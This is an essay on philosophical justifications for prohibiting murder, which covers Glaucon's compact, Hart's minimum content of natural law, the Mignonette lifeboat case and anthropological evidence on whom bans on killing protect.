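# Social-contract and stability-based justifications for prohibiting murder and other harms, and their limits

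## The question and the cases that test each answer

Nearly everyone agrees that killing another person is ordinarily wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. Writers in one long tradition appeal to the fact that people live together. Some argue that no society could last if its members were free to kill one another. Others argue that people have given up killing in exchange for their own safety, or would do so if they thought it through. Thomas Hobbes gave the tradition its modern form in 1651, and H. L. A. Hart, John Rawls, David Gauthier, T. M. Scanlon and Gilbert Harman developed very different versions of it in the twentieth century. Rival accounts are based on other things, such as the will of God or the total happiness in the world.

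An argument from social life is attractive because it requires no religious belief and ties the ban on killing to things that almost everybody wants. But if killing is wrong because a society needs a rule against it, it is unclear what protects people the society does not need. A village may get along perfectly well after some of its men have killed a passing stranger or a bedridden man with no family. Arguments from agreement face a similar difficulty, since a person who never took part in the bargain seems to have no claim under it.

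### Glaucon's compact

Glaucon gives an early statement of the bargain in Book II of Plato's *Republic*, where he sets out what he takes to be the common view of justice and challenges Socrates to refute it. On this view, it is by nature good to do injustice and bad to suffer it, but the harm of suffering it is greater than the gain from doing it. People who have experienced both, and who cannot do injustice without suffering it, conclude that they would be better off with a compact under which nobody commits or suffers injustice. They then call whatever the compact requires "just".

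Each person therefore would most like to wrong others with impunity and least like to be wronged without redress. People settle for mutual restraint, which lies in between, because they cannot count on the best outcome and have good reason to fear the worst. This reasoning applies only to people who are in some danger from one another. Someone whom nobody can hurt has no motive to agree to restraint, and others gain nothing from the restraint of a person who is unable to hurt them.

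Glaucon then imagines two rings that make their wearers invisible, like the one in a myth about a man named Gyges. He gives one to a just man and the other to an unjust man, and predicts that both will steal, sleep with whomever they choose, and kill. He infers that people keep the compact unwillingly and for fear of the consequences. Moehler, in *Contractarianism*, describes the problem in modern terms as free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without restraining oneself. Socrates replies that justice is a kind of health in the mind and so worth having for its own sake. Moehler, who defends a version of the common view, thinks this reply largely changes the subject.

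### What the word "murder" settles

Glaucon speaks of injustice in general. Applying his idea to killing requires care with the word "murder", which in ordinary use already means wrongful killing. English law includes the same condition. According to *Homicide*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, a sane person commits murder by unlawfully killing a human being, under the King's Peace, with intent to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm. The word "unlawfully" rules out self-defence and other justified killing, and "under the King's Peace" killing in wartime.

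If murder is wrongful killing, then "murder is wrong" is nearly a tautology. A pacifist and a defender of just wars can both affirm it, though only the pacifist counts every killing of an enemy soldier as murder. People who argue about capital punishment, abortion and euthanasia also often agree that murder is wrong but disagree about which killings are murder.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought this reading of "murder" was a harmful mistake. In 1956 she protested against Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman because she considered the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki mass murder. *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik, 2024) reconstructs her position partly from unpublished papers. If "murder" just means impermissible killing, she observed, the commandment against it amounts to "Thou shalt not kill human beings in cases where thou shalt not". Nobody could then argue that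 an act is wrong *because* it is murder, since they would first have to show that it was wrong.

Anscombe's own account of murder centres on the intentional killing of the innocent. She also counted as murder some killings in which the killer does not aim at death but shows a gross disregard for life, such as burning down a house for the insurance without caring who is inside. She allowed that public authority can entitle some people, such as soldiers and police officers, to kill those who are not innocent. The choice of definition matters in Stuchlik's case, in which Alfred kills innocent Betty to save five other people. A philosopher who approves of what Alfred did, and who uses "murder" in the ordinary way, will deny that he murdered her. On Anscombe's definition he did murder her, so the philosopher is defending murder.

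Stuchlik's definition has the advantage of leaving room for argument, but one can still ask why the intentional killing of the innocent is wrong, which she treats as a separate part of her project. It is simplest to keep the ordinary sense of "murder" and ask, without deciding anything in advance, which killings are wrong and why.

### Three things a theory may offer

The question of why murder is prohibited is ambiguous. Someone asking it may want a causal explanation of how groups came to have a rule against killing. Perhaps groups without one broke up, or perhaps chiefs found that they were losing warriors to feuds. Such an explanation can be true even when the rule it explains is terrible. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Charles Mills and Carole Pateman used the idea of a social contract to explain how white supremacy and male dominance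 arose, and they meant the explanation as a condemnation.

A justification of the rule gives reasons for having and keeping it, whatever its origin. One strong reason is that a society without a ban on killing would fall into civil war.

Even a good justification for a rule against killing may not explain what is wrong with a particular killing. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road at four in the morning breaks a rule that everyone has reason to want, but it is hard to name anyone the driver has wronged. Most people would say that a man who kills a hermit has wronged the hermit, and that this is why the killing is wrong. A theory that takes on this third task has to explain what is wrong with the act itself and why the victim, above all, has grounds for complaint.

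Glaucon's speech is mainly an explanation of how justice originated. It also gives each party a reason to support the compact, but that reason no longer applies when nobody is looking. Glaucon does not discuss what the wearer of the ring does to his victims beyond breaking the compact's terms.

A related distinction is between what a group believes about killing and what is true about it. Hart, a British philosopher of law, called "the morality actually accepted and shared by a given social group" its positive morality. Critical morality consists of the general principles people use to judge social institutions, including a group's positive morality. *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality* (Cuypers, 2024) applies the distinction to a British dispute about sex between men, which remained a crime until 1967. The judge Patrick Devlin defended using criminal law to enforce the accepted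 sexual morality, and Hart opposed him. Both accepted that the prevailing morality condemned the conduct and that this did not settle whether the state should punish it.

Many groups have treated foreigners, racial minorities, women or disabled people as mattering less than full members, or not at all. An accurate description of such a group's positive morality may have to include a ban on killing that did not cover everyone. Whether those killings were wrong is again a question for critical morality, which an anthropologist cannot answer by reporting what the group accepted.

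### Four families of answer

Defenders of stability-based justifications claim that a prohibition is justified because a society needs it to survive or function. Hart made this argument for a small set of basic rules, including limits on violence. Devlin extended it much further, arguing that a society disintegrates unless it enforces its shared morality.

Contractarianism descends from Hobbes, and Gauthier gave it its most developed modern form. Contractarians hold that moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage. They imagine people in a state of nature, where no agreement or government restrains anyone, and ask what terms for leaving it would benefit each of them. Jan Narveson, another contractarian, argues that people have reason to accept such terms both because others can prey on them and because everyone can gain from cooperation. David Hume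 held a closely related view, in which rules grow out of repeated dealings and the habits these form, without an imagined contract.

Contractualism has a similar name to contractarianism but different foundations, which Moehler traces to Kant. Contractualists hold that moral rules are those that people can justify to each person as an equal. Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know who they would turn out to be. Scanlon asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and counted an act as wrong if such principles would disallow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* distinguishes the two views by motive. A contractarian wants to justify herself to others in order to get them to do what serves her interests, while a contractualist regards wanting to justify herself as part of being a moral agent.

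Two forms of relativism are relevant to killing. Harman defended agreement relativism, the view that a person's moral duties depend on a tacit agreement to which that person is a party. Cultural relativists hold that a culture's norms determine right and wrong, so right and wrong vary between cultures. Both views drop the other families' usual assumption that a single answer about a killing holds for everyone who considers it.

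### Whom the ban covers, and for whose sake

Two terms help state what these families disagree about. The scope of a prohibition is the set of beings it protects. A being has moral standing if others owe duties to it directly, and not only for someone else's sake. *Moral Status* divides this into two conditions: moral agents have obligations about how they treat the being, and they have them for its sake.

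A rule can include a being in its scope without giving it standing. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it might lead people to treat other human beings badly. A rule based on that argument would cover animals but give them no standing. A similar argument could protect infants, because people who were shown no tenderness in childhood may grow up dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* collects several such arguments and points out that the reasons they provide, even if good, are for the sake of other beings.

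That entry also treats the reasons that come with full moral status as independent of contracts and special relationships, so that any moral agent would have them. Most people's convictions fit this description. But it is not neutral between theories, because a theorist who derives every duty from agreement must either dispute it or show how an agreement could give such reasons to every moral agent.

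### The four people

This report compares the theories using four imagined victims, each of whom lacks something that at least one of the theories relies on. The cases test the theories against ordinary moral belief, which protects infants and people with severe cognitive impairments as fully as healthy adults. A theorist may decide that ordinary belief is wrong about one of the four, but then has to say so and explain the error.

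**The foreigner** has no trade, treaty or family ties with the killer's society, and no army at home that might retaliate. English judges considered a similar case in *Regina v Page* (1954), when a British corporal appealed against his conviction by a court martial in Egypt for murdering an Egyptian in an Egyptian village. He argued in part that the common law of murder protected only British subjects, but the appeal failed. A court can settle the scope of a law, but a philosopher must also give the reason for it. A satisfactory answer would show that the killer wrongs the foreigner, and would not rely on the risk of reprisals or the chance that men who kill abroad will come home and kill their neighbours.

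**The weak person** can neither threaten anyone nor contribute anything. This is the hardest case for a theory of mutual advantage, in which each party must gain from including the others. The entry on contractarianism notes that such a theory risks leaving severely disabled people, the global poor and animals outside the realm of justice. Two indirect replies are that relatives would grieve and that anyone might become disabled and want protection then. These replies may well widen the scope of the ban, but a full answer has to establish the weak person's standing by showing that others owe the duty to that person, even if the person has no relatives and a condition that nobody else will ever develop.

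**The dissenter** lives within the society but rejects its authority or some of its moral rules. One problem is what binds the dissenter. In 2014 the Court of Appeal in London considered the case of two men whom a jury had convicted of murdering an off-duty British soldier. According to the Inner Temple Library's summary of *Regina v Adebolajo* (2014), a defendant's claim to be a soldier of Allah at war with the United Kingdom was no defence. The trial judge had told the jury that the "Queen's peace" meant only that the *victim* was not engaged in war or rebellion against the state. *Counsel*'s report of *R v Adebolajo* records that the court rejected a challenge to that direction. The killer's own allegiance was therefore irrelevant. Someone who bases duties on agreement cannot set that allegiance aside so quickly, because they must first answer whether the killer's refusal to agree releases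 him from the duty.

The other problem is explaining what protects dissenters, such as heretics and conscientious objectors, who may endanger nobody. An adequate theory would show that people who reject a society's rules are still protected from harm and still bound not to kill. It would also have to distinguish dissent from armed attack, as the judge's direction did.

**The undiscovered victim** is killed by someone who is never found out. Nobody misses the victim, no rumour spreads, and no one feels less safe or learns a bad example. Gyges' ring presents the killer's side of this case, but it runs together two separate questions. One is why a person who is certain to escape punishment should hold back, and the other is what is wrong with the killing if that person goes ahead. The answer has to hold even if the secret is kept for ever, so it must find the wrong in what happened between the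 killer and the victim. Replying that secrets tend to come out would make the act a bad gamble and its wrongness a matter of luck. One can also combine the cases, as when a stranger smothers a dying traveller in the night, far from her home, and buries her. She has no society behind her, nothing to bargain with and nobody to find her grave.

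## The argument that no society could survive without a ban on killing

Hart's stability-based justification assumes only that most people want to stay alive and that some obvious facts about human beings and their world hold. He concludes that a society must restrict killing if it is to last. He sketched the argument in a few pages of *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) and developed it more fully in *Laws and Morals*, the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

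Both works defend legal positivism, which Hart understood as the claim that laws need not satisfy any demand of morality to be laws. His opponents were natural lawyers, who hold that human reason can discover principles of right conduct and that man-made law is valid only if it conforms to them. The classical natural lawyers thought that every kind of thing had a proper end, as an acorn's is to grow into an oak. Aristotle included cultivating the intellect in the human end, and Aquinas included knowing God. Hart pointed out that people disagree deeply about such ends. But Hobbes and Hume had settled for the modest aim of survival, and Hart thought this much of the tradition was sound. He called the rules that follow from this aim "the minimum content of natural law".

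### From the wish to live to a rule against violence

Hart's reasoning about killing has five steps:

1. People generally want to go on living.
2. They are vulnerable to one another, roughly equal in power, limited in altruism, short of resources, and imperfect in understanding and strength of will.
3. Given those facts, people would have no reason to obey any rules willingly if the rules did not limit violence.
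4. Unless enough people obey willingly, nobody can force the rest to obey.
5. So a society must limit violence if it is to last.

Hart treats it as a plain fact, which could have been otherwise, that nearly all people want to live, even in terrible misery. He does not claim that they ought to. He gives two reasons for basing his argument on this wish rather than another. Without it, people could not make sense of ideas such as danger, harm, disease and cure. And anyone who asks how human beings should live together already assumes that they mean to live.

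Hart calls the five facts in the second step truisms, and each plays a different role in the argument. **Vulnerability** gives the rule something to forbid, because people sometimes attack each other and human bodies are easy to injure. Hart asks what point there could be, for beings like us, in having other rules if we had none against violence. For example, a rule about who owns a field is not much use to a farmer whose neighbour may kill him for it.

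**Approximate equality** explains why even strong people have reason to accept the rule. Although some people are stronger or cleverer than others, no one can dominate the rest for long without help, and even the strongest man has to sleep. Hart imagined a world without this equality, in which giants among pygmies would gain a great deal from aggression and very little from compromise. The weak would submit to whichever strong man offered the best terms, and the strong men would fight one another from time to time. He thought relations between states, which differ enormously in strength, had long looked rather like this.

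**Limited altruism** makes the rule both necessary and possible. Human beings fall between angels, who would never be tempted to hurt anyone and so would not need the rule, and devils, who would want to destroy others at any cost to themselves and so would not keep it.

**Limited resources** mainly support a different part of the minimum content. People have to grow food and keep it until they eat it, so they need some form of property, though not necessarily private property. They also divide up their work, so they need a way to make binding promises. Limited resources are indirectly connected with killing because scarce goods are among the things people fight over.

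**Limited understanding and strength of will** explain the need for punishment. Most people can see that they benefit from mutual restraint, but everyone is sometimes tempted to take the benefits without accepting the restrictions. Hart says that, except in very small, close-knit groups, it would be foolish to obey if no one restrained those who did not. He therefore sees punishment mainly as a guarantee that people who obey willingly will not be exploited by those who don't, rather than as the usual motive for obeying.

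However, someone has to do the punishing, and those people cannot all be acting under threat from somebody else, which is why willing cooperation matters so much to the argument. Police, judges and ordinary supporters must together be stronger than the offenders, and they will not support a system that leaves them open to attack. Hart allows that some may cooperate because they calculate that the rules serve their long-term interests, some because they care about other people, and some because they respect the rules for their own sake.

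### Reasons, causes and "natural necessity"

The argument is meant to justify the rule, not to explain how it arose. Hart illustrates the difference by supposing that psychologists might discover that no population can maintain a moral code unless its members were fed and cared for in a certain way in infancy. That care would be a cause of their having a code, but not their reason for having one. The five facts are different because they bear on people's aims, so a person who wants to live and understands the facts can see the point of restricting violence.

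Skubik's *The Minimum Content of Natural Law* quotes an illustration from John Eatman in which someone asks why he should want a law against theft. Eatman replies that other people are able and sometimes willing to take his property, that he is vulnerable to attack, and that he may not survive the loss. The threat of punishment gives him some assurance that others will restrain themselves if he does. Hart also asserts that all societies have rules against violence and theft, a separate claim that depends on the anthropological record.

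Hart calls the need for these rules a "natural necessity". He means that human beings could not live together without limits on violence while they and their world remain roughly as they are. He rejects the view that protection from violence is part of the meaning of "legal system", because we can conceive of creatures who live together without it. He also rejects the view that most legal systems just happen to provide it, because human beings need it. The need for water is similar, since we can conceive of a creature that never drinks, but humans must drink to survive.

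Green (2008), in *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*, defends this use of the word "necessity". Hart means only that a connection cannot fail to hold, and he lets the connection depend on stable facts such as our having bodies and being mortal. Green thinks it would be misleading to call the connection a mere contingency, since only a change in human nature would break it.

To show what the necessity depends on, Hart imagines that people have impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and extract food from the air by an internal chemical process. Rules against violence and rules of property would then lose the special status they have for us. In *Laws and Morals*, he writes that if people could not injure one another, "one obvious reason" for the commandment against killing would vanish.

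Skubik thinks the shells would change less than Hart supposes, and borrows a reply from Lucas about tortoises. A group of tortoises could not hurt a stubborn member of their species, but they could undo everything it did or imprison it by standing in a circle around it. Skubik concludes that social rules are necessary because people have interests that others can damage, and that bodily injury is only one way of damaging them. He seems right that people with shells would still want rules, and even ways of enforcing them, but those rules would be about obstruction and confinement. Hart's claim about killing still holds, because a ban on killing would be pointless among people whom nobody could kill.

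The example is a bigger problem for the argument if only some people have shells. Those people would need no protection from the others, and their own survival would give them no reason to spare anyone. The argument works for human beings because they are all in danger from one another.

### A killing in a lifeboat

The argument also assumes that resources are limited but not extremely scarce. Hume held that rules of justice lose their point and their hold on people in both extreme want and extreme abundance. Hart does not discuss extreme want in his chapter, but Skubik finds a footnote in an essay Hart published six years earlier, where he distinguishes competing with other people from coercing them. Hart says there that in extreme scarcity the distinction "will not be worth drawing" and, borrowing a phrase from Locke, that natural rights matter only "where peace is possible".

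The High Court of England and Wales considered such a situation in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), which Skubik recounts in detail. The yacht *Mignonette* was sailing from England to Australia when she sank in the South Atlantic on 5 July 1884, some 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. Her crew of four escaped in an open boat: Thomas Dudley, the captain; Edwin Stephens, the mate; Edmund Brooks, a seaman; and Richard Parker, who was seventeen. They had two small tins of turnips and no fresh water. They caught a turtle, which lasted until the twelfth day, and then had nothing to eat for eight days. Dudley proposed drawing lots to decide who should die to feed the others, but Brooks refused. By then Parker was nearly unconscious from drinking sea water. On 25 July, with Stephens's agreement, Dudley cut Parker's throat. The three men lived on the body until a German ship picked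 them up four days later.

Dudley told the authorities everything and was astonished when they arrested him. The jury returned a special verdict, stating the facts and leaving the judges to decide whether they amounted to murder. The jurors found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he would probably have died before them. They also found that "there was no greater necessity for killing the boy" than for killing any of the other three (*Dudley Stephens excerpts*).

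Lord Coleridge, giving the judgment of five judges, held that this was murder. The English authorities, as he read them, allowed a private person to kill out of necessity only in defence against violence, and Parker had threatened nobody. He quoted the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that a man who can escape a deadly attack only by killing an innocent bystander "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent". Coleridge also denied that anyone has an absolute duty to preserve his own life, since soldiers and ships' captains sometimes have a duty to give theirs up. He further objected that a defence of necessity would let the person who stood to benefit from a killing judge whether it was necessary. In this case the men had picked "the weakest, the youngest, the most unresisting". The court sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, and three days later the Crown commuted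 the sentence to six months in prison.

According to Hart, the wish to survive ordinarily gives people a reason to accept the ban on killing. But in the boat, that wish gave Dudley and Stephens a reason to break it. Parker was also too weak to resist, so the rough equality that makes restraint worthwhile was gone. Skubik considers a way of accepting this result, which he takes from the 1842 American case *United States v. Holmes*. The crew of an overloaded lifeboat had thrown fourteen passengers into the sea, and counsel for one of the sailors argued that everyone aboard had returned to a state of nature. The judge told the jury that the criminal law does not apply in a true case of necessity, because "law is made to meet but the ordinary exigencies of life". On this view, the ban on killing no longer applied in Dudley's boat, and Hart's footnote suggests the same.

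Skubik himself is not convinced. People in a lifeboat grew up in a society and bring its ideas of fairness with them. Dudley's proposal to draw lots came from a recognised custom of the sea. So the men could still ask what fairness required, even if people who had always lived in such want might never have developed the idea of fairness.

A defender of the stability-based justification could also reply that a society may be safer if its courts refuse to make exceptions. Coleridge had this in mind when he warned that a defence of necessity might become a "legal cloak for unbridled passion and atrocious crime". The British government, too, was anxious not to seem to tolerate what sailors regarded as normal. These considerations gave the court a good reason to convict, but they would not have given Dudley, starving on the twentieth day, any reason of self-preservation to spare Parker. Coleridge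 thought that Dudley had a duty to die, if necessary, rather than kill Parker, and nobody can derive such a duty from each person's wish to stay alive. Hart could accept this, because he offered his minimum only as the part of morality that no society can do without.

### "A vast rightless slave population"

Hart himself concedes a more serious limit near the end of his 1958 discussion. A legal system could meet the minimum and still be "hideously oppressive". It could apply its laws with perfect impartiality while denying "a vast rightless slave population" any protection from violence and theft. It would fail to meet the minimum only if its rules protected nobody, not even the slave owners, and Hart says it would then be no more than a set of meaningless taboos.

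Hart returns to the point in *Laws and Morals*. He says that a viable society must offer "some of its members" a system of mutual restraint, but "it need not, unfortunately, offer them to all". He illustrates this with a scene from Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, in which Aunt Sally asks Huck whether a steamboat explosion hurt anyone. Huck says that it did not, though it killed a black man, and she replies that this was lucky, because sometimes people do get hurt. Hart says the exchange sums up a morality that "has often prevailed among men", and he mentions Nazi Germany and South Africa as recent parallels. Members of a dominant group may be very sensitive to one another's claims but indifferent to those of their slaves. They may even think it a serious moral offence to show a slave the concern they show each other.

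The fourth step of the argument allows this, because it requires willing cooperation only from enough people to make coercion of the others possible. Once the willing have organised their power, they can use it against offenders who are protected by the rules but break them, and equally to hold down people whom the rules never protected. Hart says that the subject group may be large or small, depending on how well armed, united and disciplined its masters are and how well it can organise. Law increases the danger because a state can oppress large numbers of people whose support it does not need, whereas a community with no courts or officials depends on general acceptance of its rules.

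Hart's premise about equality does not rule this out, even though slaves are as strong and as clever as their owners. He claims only that no *individual* can dominate the others without cooperation, which does not imply that groups are equal. A group whose members cooperate can dominate people who are scattered and unarmed.

The claim that slave societies are unstable only partly rescues the argument. Hart agrees that a system run for a dominant group may become steadily more repressive and face the threat of revolt, while a fair one is likely to keep the allegiance of most of its members. This gives the masters a reason to treat a large and restless population better, but the reason weakens as the subject group gets smaller, more helpless and more in need of protection.

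A society may also forbid the killing of slaves but, as Hart observes, regard it only as a waste of public resources or an offence against the owner. The ban then covers slaves but gives them no moral standing. Foreigners and weak people are in an even worse position, because the dominant group may have no use for their labour. Hart plainly thinks it is wrong to leave such people unprotected. He says that denying basic protection to any class of human beings willing to accept the same restraints offends principles that all modern states at least profess, and that slaves have "every moral reason to revolt". These are judgments of critical morality, and he does not present them as consequences of the argument from survival.

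### Is survival too thin an aim?

Many natural lawyers think Hart reached this position because he assumed too little about human ends. Green cites a complaint by John Finnis, a leading modern natural lawyer, that Hart's list of indisputable human ends has only one entry. Finnis's own list includes life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. With a fuller account of what people live together for, one might hope to show that law has to do more than keep some of them alive.

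Hart had anticipated this in 1958, when he wrote that beyond survival, people's purposes for living in society are "too conflicting and varying" to support much more necessary content. He also rejected Devlin's view that the whole of a society's shared morality is essential to its existence. Green thinks that, if anything, Hart claimed too much. Some legal systems put survival at risk for national glory, religious purity or unrestrained consumption, but they are still legal systems. According to Green, they all regulate, well or badly, whatever the society or its elite considers most important.

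Finnis has a subtler objection to the internal logic of Hart's argument. Hart concludes his discussion of punishment by saying that "what reason demands is voluntary co-operation in a coercive system". Finnis (2007), in *On Hart's Ways*, asks what sort of system could deserve a reasonable person's cooperation. He answers that Hart must be assuming a system designed for the common good of its members. Finnis accepts that there are plenty of unjust laws. He compares them to medicines that damage people's health, which exist but do not help explain why medicine is worth having.

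This is a good account of what a slave could reasonably demand before cooperating, but a less successful reading of Hart, who counts calculations of long-term interest among the motives for cooperating. A slave owner who supports the law because it protects him and his property is doing what Hart's argument requires. To show that the owner is unreasonable, Finnis needs another premise, that the slave's good counts too. That premise may well be true, but it does not follow from the owner's wish to survive.

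Sherwin (1986), in *Opening Hart's Concept of Law*, offers another reason to think that Hart's minimum content demands little. Sherwin argues that officials who care only about themselves could impose rules by force, and secure general submission to them, without violating it. Hoffmaster had seen a principle of fairness in Hart's concern about people who enjoy the advantages of a system and avoid its burdens. Sherwin replies that a person can have this concern purely for their own safety, while taking up a moral standpoint means being willing to put one's own interests second. Sherwin concludes that the minimum content is at most "pre-moral". Hart did not claim much more than that. He said that the necessary rules *overlap* with moral principles against murder, violence and theft, and a person can follow such a rule without having a moral reason for it.

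Skubik tries to extend the argument by adding a second universal concern. He doubts that survival is the only interest reflected in every social code, and notes that it is unclear whether Hart means the survival of the individual or of the society. He says every known code also answers some version of Cain's question in the Bible, "Am I my brother's keeper?", which asks whom people should care for and how much. Skubik infers that law must serve interests that people share, and that a system which regularly denies some people basic reciprocity is, for them, only coercion and not law.

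The slaves in Hart's example would probably agree with that description, and Hart himself says only fear makes them obey. But Skubik admits societies have answered Cain's question in various ways. A slave owner who says he must look after his family and the other owners has given one such answer, and the fact that everybody asks the question does not show that his answer is wrong.

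## Whether every society forbids murder, and whom the ban protects

Hart said that all societies have rules against violence, a claim that anthropologists' findings can support or undermine. The American philosopher James Rachels made a similar claim in reply to cultural relativists, in a textbook that his son Stuart later revised. James wanted to show that cultures share more values than their customs suggest.

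Rachels and Rachels (2019), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, imagine a society in which people may kill one another at will and nobody disapproves. No one there could feel safe. People would stay on guard, avoid each other as much as possible and try to become self-sufficient, so no large society could exist. Some might form smaller groups where they felt safe, but those groups would be small societies with a rule against murder. Rachels and Rachels conclude that the rule is "a necessary feature of society" and add that every culture has it, although cultures disagree about the exceptions.

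The retreat into small groups is the cleverest part of the argument, because it shows that people who seem to live without the rule still follow it within their groups. But a man who joins a band for safety only needs the other members not to kill him. He does not need them to spare people in the next valley, and he may prefer companions who are ready to kill those people. So the argument gives each group a reason to protect its own members, but not anyone else.

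The ban may not even protect all of a society's members. Rachels and Rachels compare a society that bans murder with one where anybody may kill anybody, but many arrangements fall in between. For example, a group could allow parents to kill newborns, and its adults would be just as safe as before, since none of them will be a newborn again.

Someone who says that every society forbids murder might therefore mean any of these:

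- Every society restricts some killing.
- Every society restricts the killing of its own members.
- Every society restricts the killing of any human being, including outsiders.

### Killing within the group

In 1955 the American anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn wrote that "every culture has a concept of murder", a remark that *A Critique of Ethical Relativism* quotes as evidence of common ground between moral codes. Kluckhohn added that cultures distinguish murder from execution, killing in war and other justified homicides. He was summarizing what anthropologists knew, not reporting a count from a sample of societies. If murder is wrongful killing, any culture that condemns some killings has a concept of murder, whoever the victims are. Kluckhohn's remark therefore supports the claim that every society restricts some killing, but it does not show which killings.

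In *Anthropology and Legal Theory*, MacCormack (1978) compared Hart's list of necessary rules with studies of societies that had no central government or organised power structure. These societies are a good test because Hart's premise of approximate equality holds most fully where nobody commands an armed following. MacCormack reports that all of them have a rule against one member killing another, even those "much given to fighting". Hart's other rules are less widespread. Some of these societies treat an injury as serious only if the victim is likely to die, and the simplest have no explicit rule about keeping promises.

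MacCormack qualifies his finding. He leaves aside the hard question of where each group draws its boundaries, and he notes that groups often accept that certain categories of people may be killed with impunity.

Rachels and Rachels describe a well-known case among the Arctic peoples whom outsiders used to call Eskimos. The explorer Knud Rasmussen met a woman who had borne twenty children and killed ten of them at birth. Parents could choose to do this without stigma, and they killed girls more often than boys. When old people became too feeble, families also left them in the snow to die.

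According to Rachels and Rachels, the parents valued their children much as we do, but their circumstances were far harsher. A mother nursed each child for four years or more and could carry only one baby as the family moved in search of food. Men hunted, and many died young. By one estimate, if no girls had been killed, an average local group would have had about one and a half times as many women as hunters. Parents killed a baby only as a last resort, and adoption was common.

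This account may fairly describe what the parents felt, but it explains the killing of infants by the group's need to survive, which is also how Rachels and Rachels explain the ban on murder. So in hard enough conditions, the group's survival is a reason to protect a healthy hunter but also a reason to allow the killing of a newborn girl.

Many societies have also allowed people to kill fellow members in revenge. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) cites earlier surveys in which 90 of 168 societies regarded vengeance by a kin group as legitimate, and 38 regarded it as a moral duty. Revenge for a killing is compatible with a ban on killing, and may be the only way to enforce one where there are no police. Killing in revenge for other wrongs is harder to reconcile with a ban. An ethnography of the Pashtun of Swat, in what is now northern Pakistan, describes "revenge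 murder" as the proper response to any serious insult. *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) quotes this passage, and also quotes the same ethnographer on the strong value that the Pashtun placed on neighbourliness.

People in modern states disagree about exceptions too. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save several. The general pattern of preferences was the same in every country studied, but its strength varied substantially.

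The record therefore supports the claim that every known society generally restricts the killing of its own members, but it does not show that every society protects every member. The very young and the very old are among those most often left out.

### Killing strangers

MacCormack found no similar agreement about killings between groups. He says there may be no rule against killing members of another group, at least where the two groups are not closely connected by blood or marriage. Edward Westermarck, a Finnish sociologist, had drawn the same contrast in *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906), using a large collection of reports by travellers and missionaries. The peoples in these reports generally condemned killing within the community but usually allowed, and often praised, killing strangers.

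In *Patterns of Culture*, Benedict (1934) supported her relativism with an example from the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast of Canada. By her account, the Kwakiutl regarded any death in the family, even from disease, as an affront that another death had to wipe out. After a chief's sister and her daughter died, a party set out, found seven men and two children asleep, and killed them, though nobody had accused them of anything. The party "felt good" when they got home that evening.

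One clear case of this kind is enough to refute the claim that every society restricts the killing of any human being. Some societies do have such a restriction. English law, for example, protected the Egyptian villager whom Corporal Page killed. But other societies have done without this rule for generations, so it cannot be one that every society needs.

### Coding the ethnographic record

Curry and colleagues wanted better evidence of shared values than a scholar's impression of the literature. They think morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. They tested this on 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of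 ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of how a people lives). For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained observer had stayed there for more than a year.

The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and related subjects and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. In 961 of the 962 cases they recorded, the behaviour was considered good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly, because it showed he was not afraid of anybody.

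This is impressive evidence that people approve of cooperation, but none of the seven behaviours is refraining from killing. Under the coders' instructions, some killing even counted as cooperation. The examples of helping family included "avenging the death of a relative", and those of helping the group included going to war to defend it. Not stealing was listed under respect for property, but with the note "from your group at least", so a society could score well on all seven and still raid its neighbours.

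In a published comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that it had overlooked something more basic. He suspected that anyone who punched somebody in the face would have a lot to answer for in any community in the world. Curry and colleagues replied that their theory instead predicts that people will condemn harm that damages cooperation, approve of harm that supports it, such as punishment, and regard harm in some conflicts between groups as "morally neutral". They said this prediction still needed testing. If it is right, the limited scope of the ban on killing is what we should expect from a morality that grew out of cooperation.

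Alfano and colleagues later used a computer to extend the study to 256 societies. They listed words associated with each of the seven values, such as "clan" and "birthright", and measured how often these appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Most of the values turned up in most societies, with small differences between regions. But a word count cannot distinguish a passage that praises loyalty to family from one that condemns it. The program also mislabeled many passages. Among paragraphs that people had already coded, it correctly identified 110 as concerning family values and wrongly identified another 469. When the researchers read some of the passages, they found several in which people admired theft, including a report that the Bedouin thought stealing an enemy's cattle "an exploit to be proud of". Property, like life, seems to have been better protected inside the group than outside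 it.

Both studies are limited by the archive they use. The sources for the 60 societies date from 1704 to 2009, with an average publication date of 1961, and were not written to answer this question. An observer who arrived after a colonial government had started hanging people for murder might well have recorded a ban that was partly the government's. Observers can also impose their own categories. In an Alaskan community that MacCormack describes, people normally left each other's property alone, but a man whose canoe had been destroyed by someone with a grievance would typically only tell everybody that he himself had behaved properly. MacCormack thinks saying that this community had a *rule* against destroying property would be a distortion.

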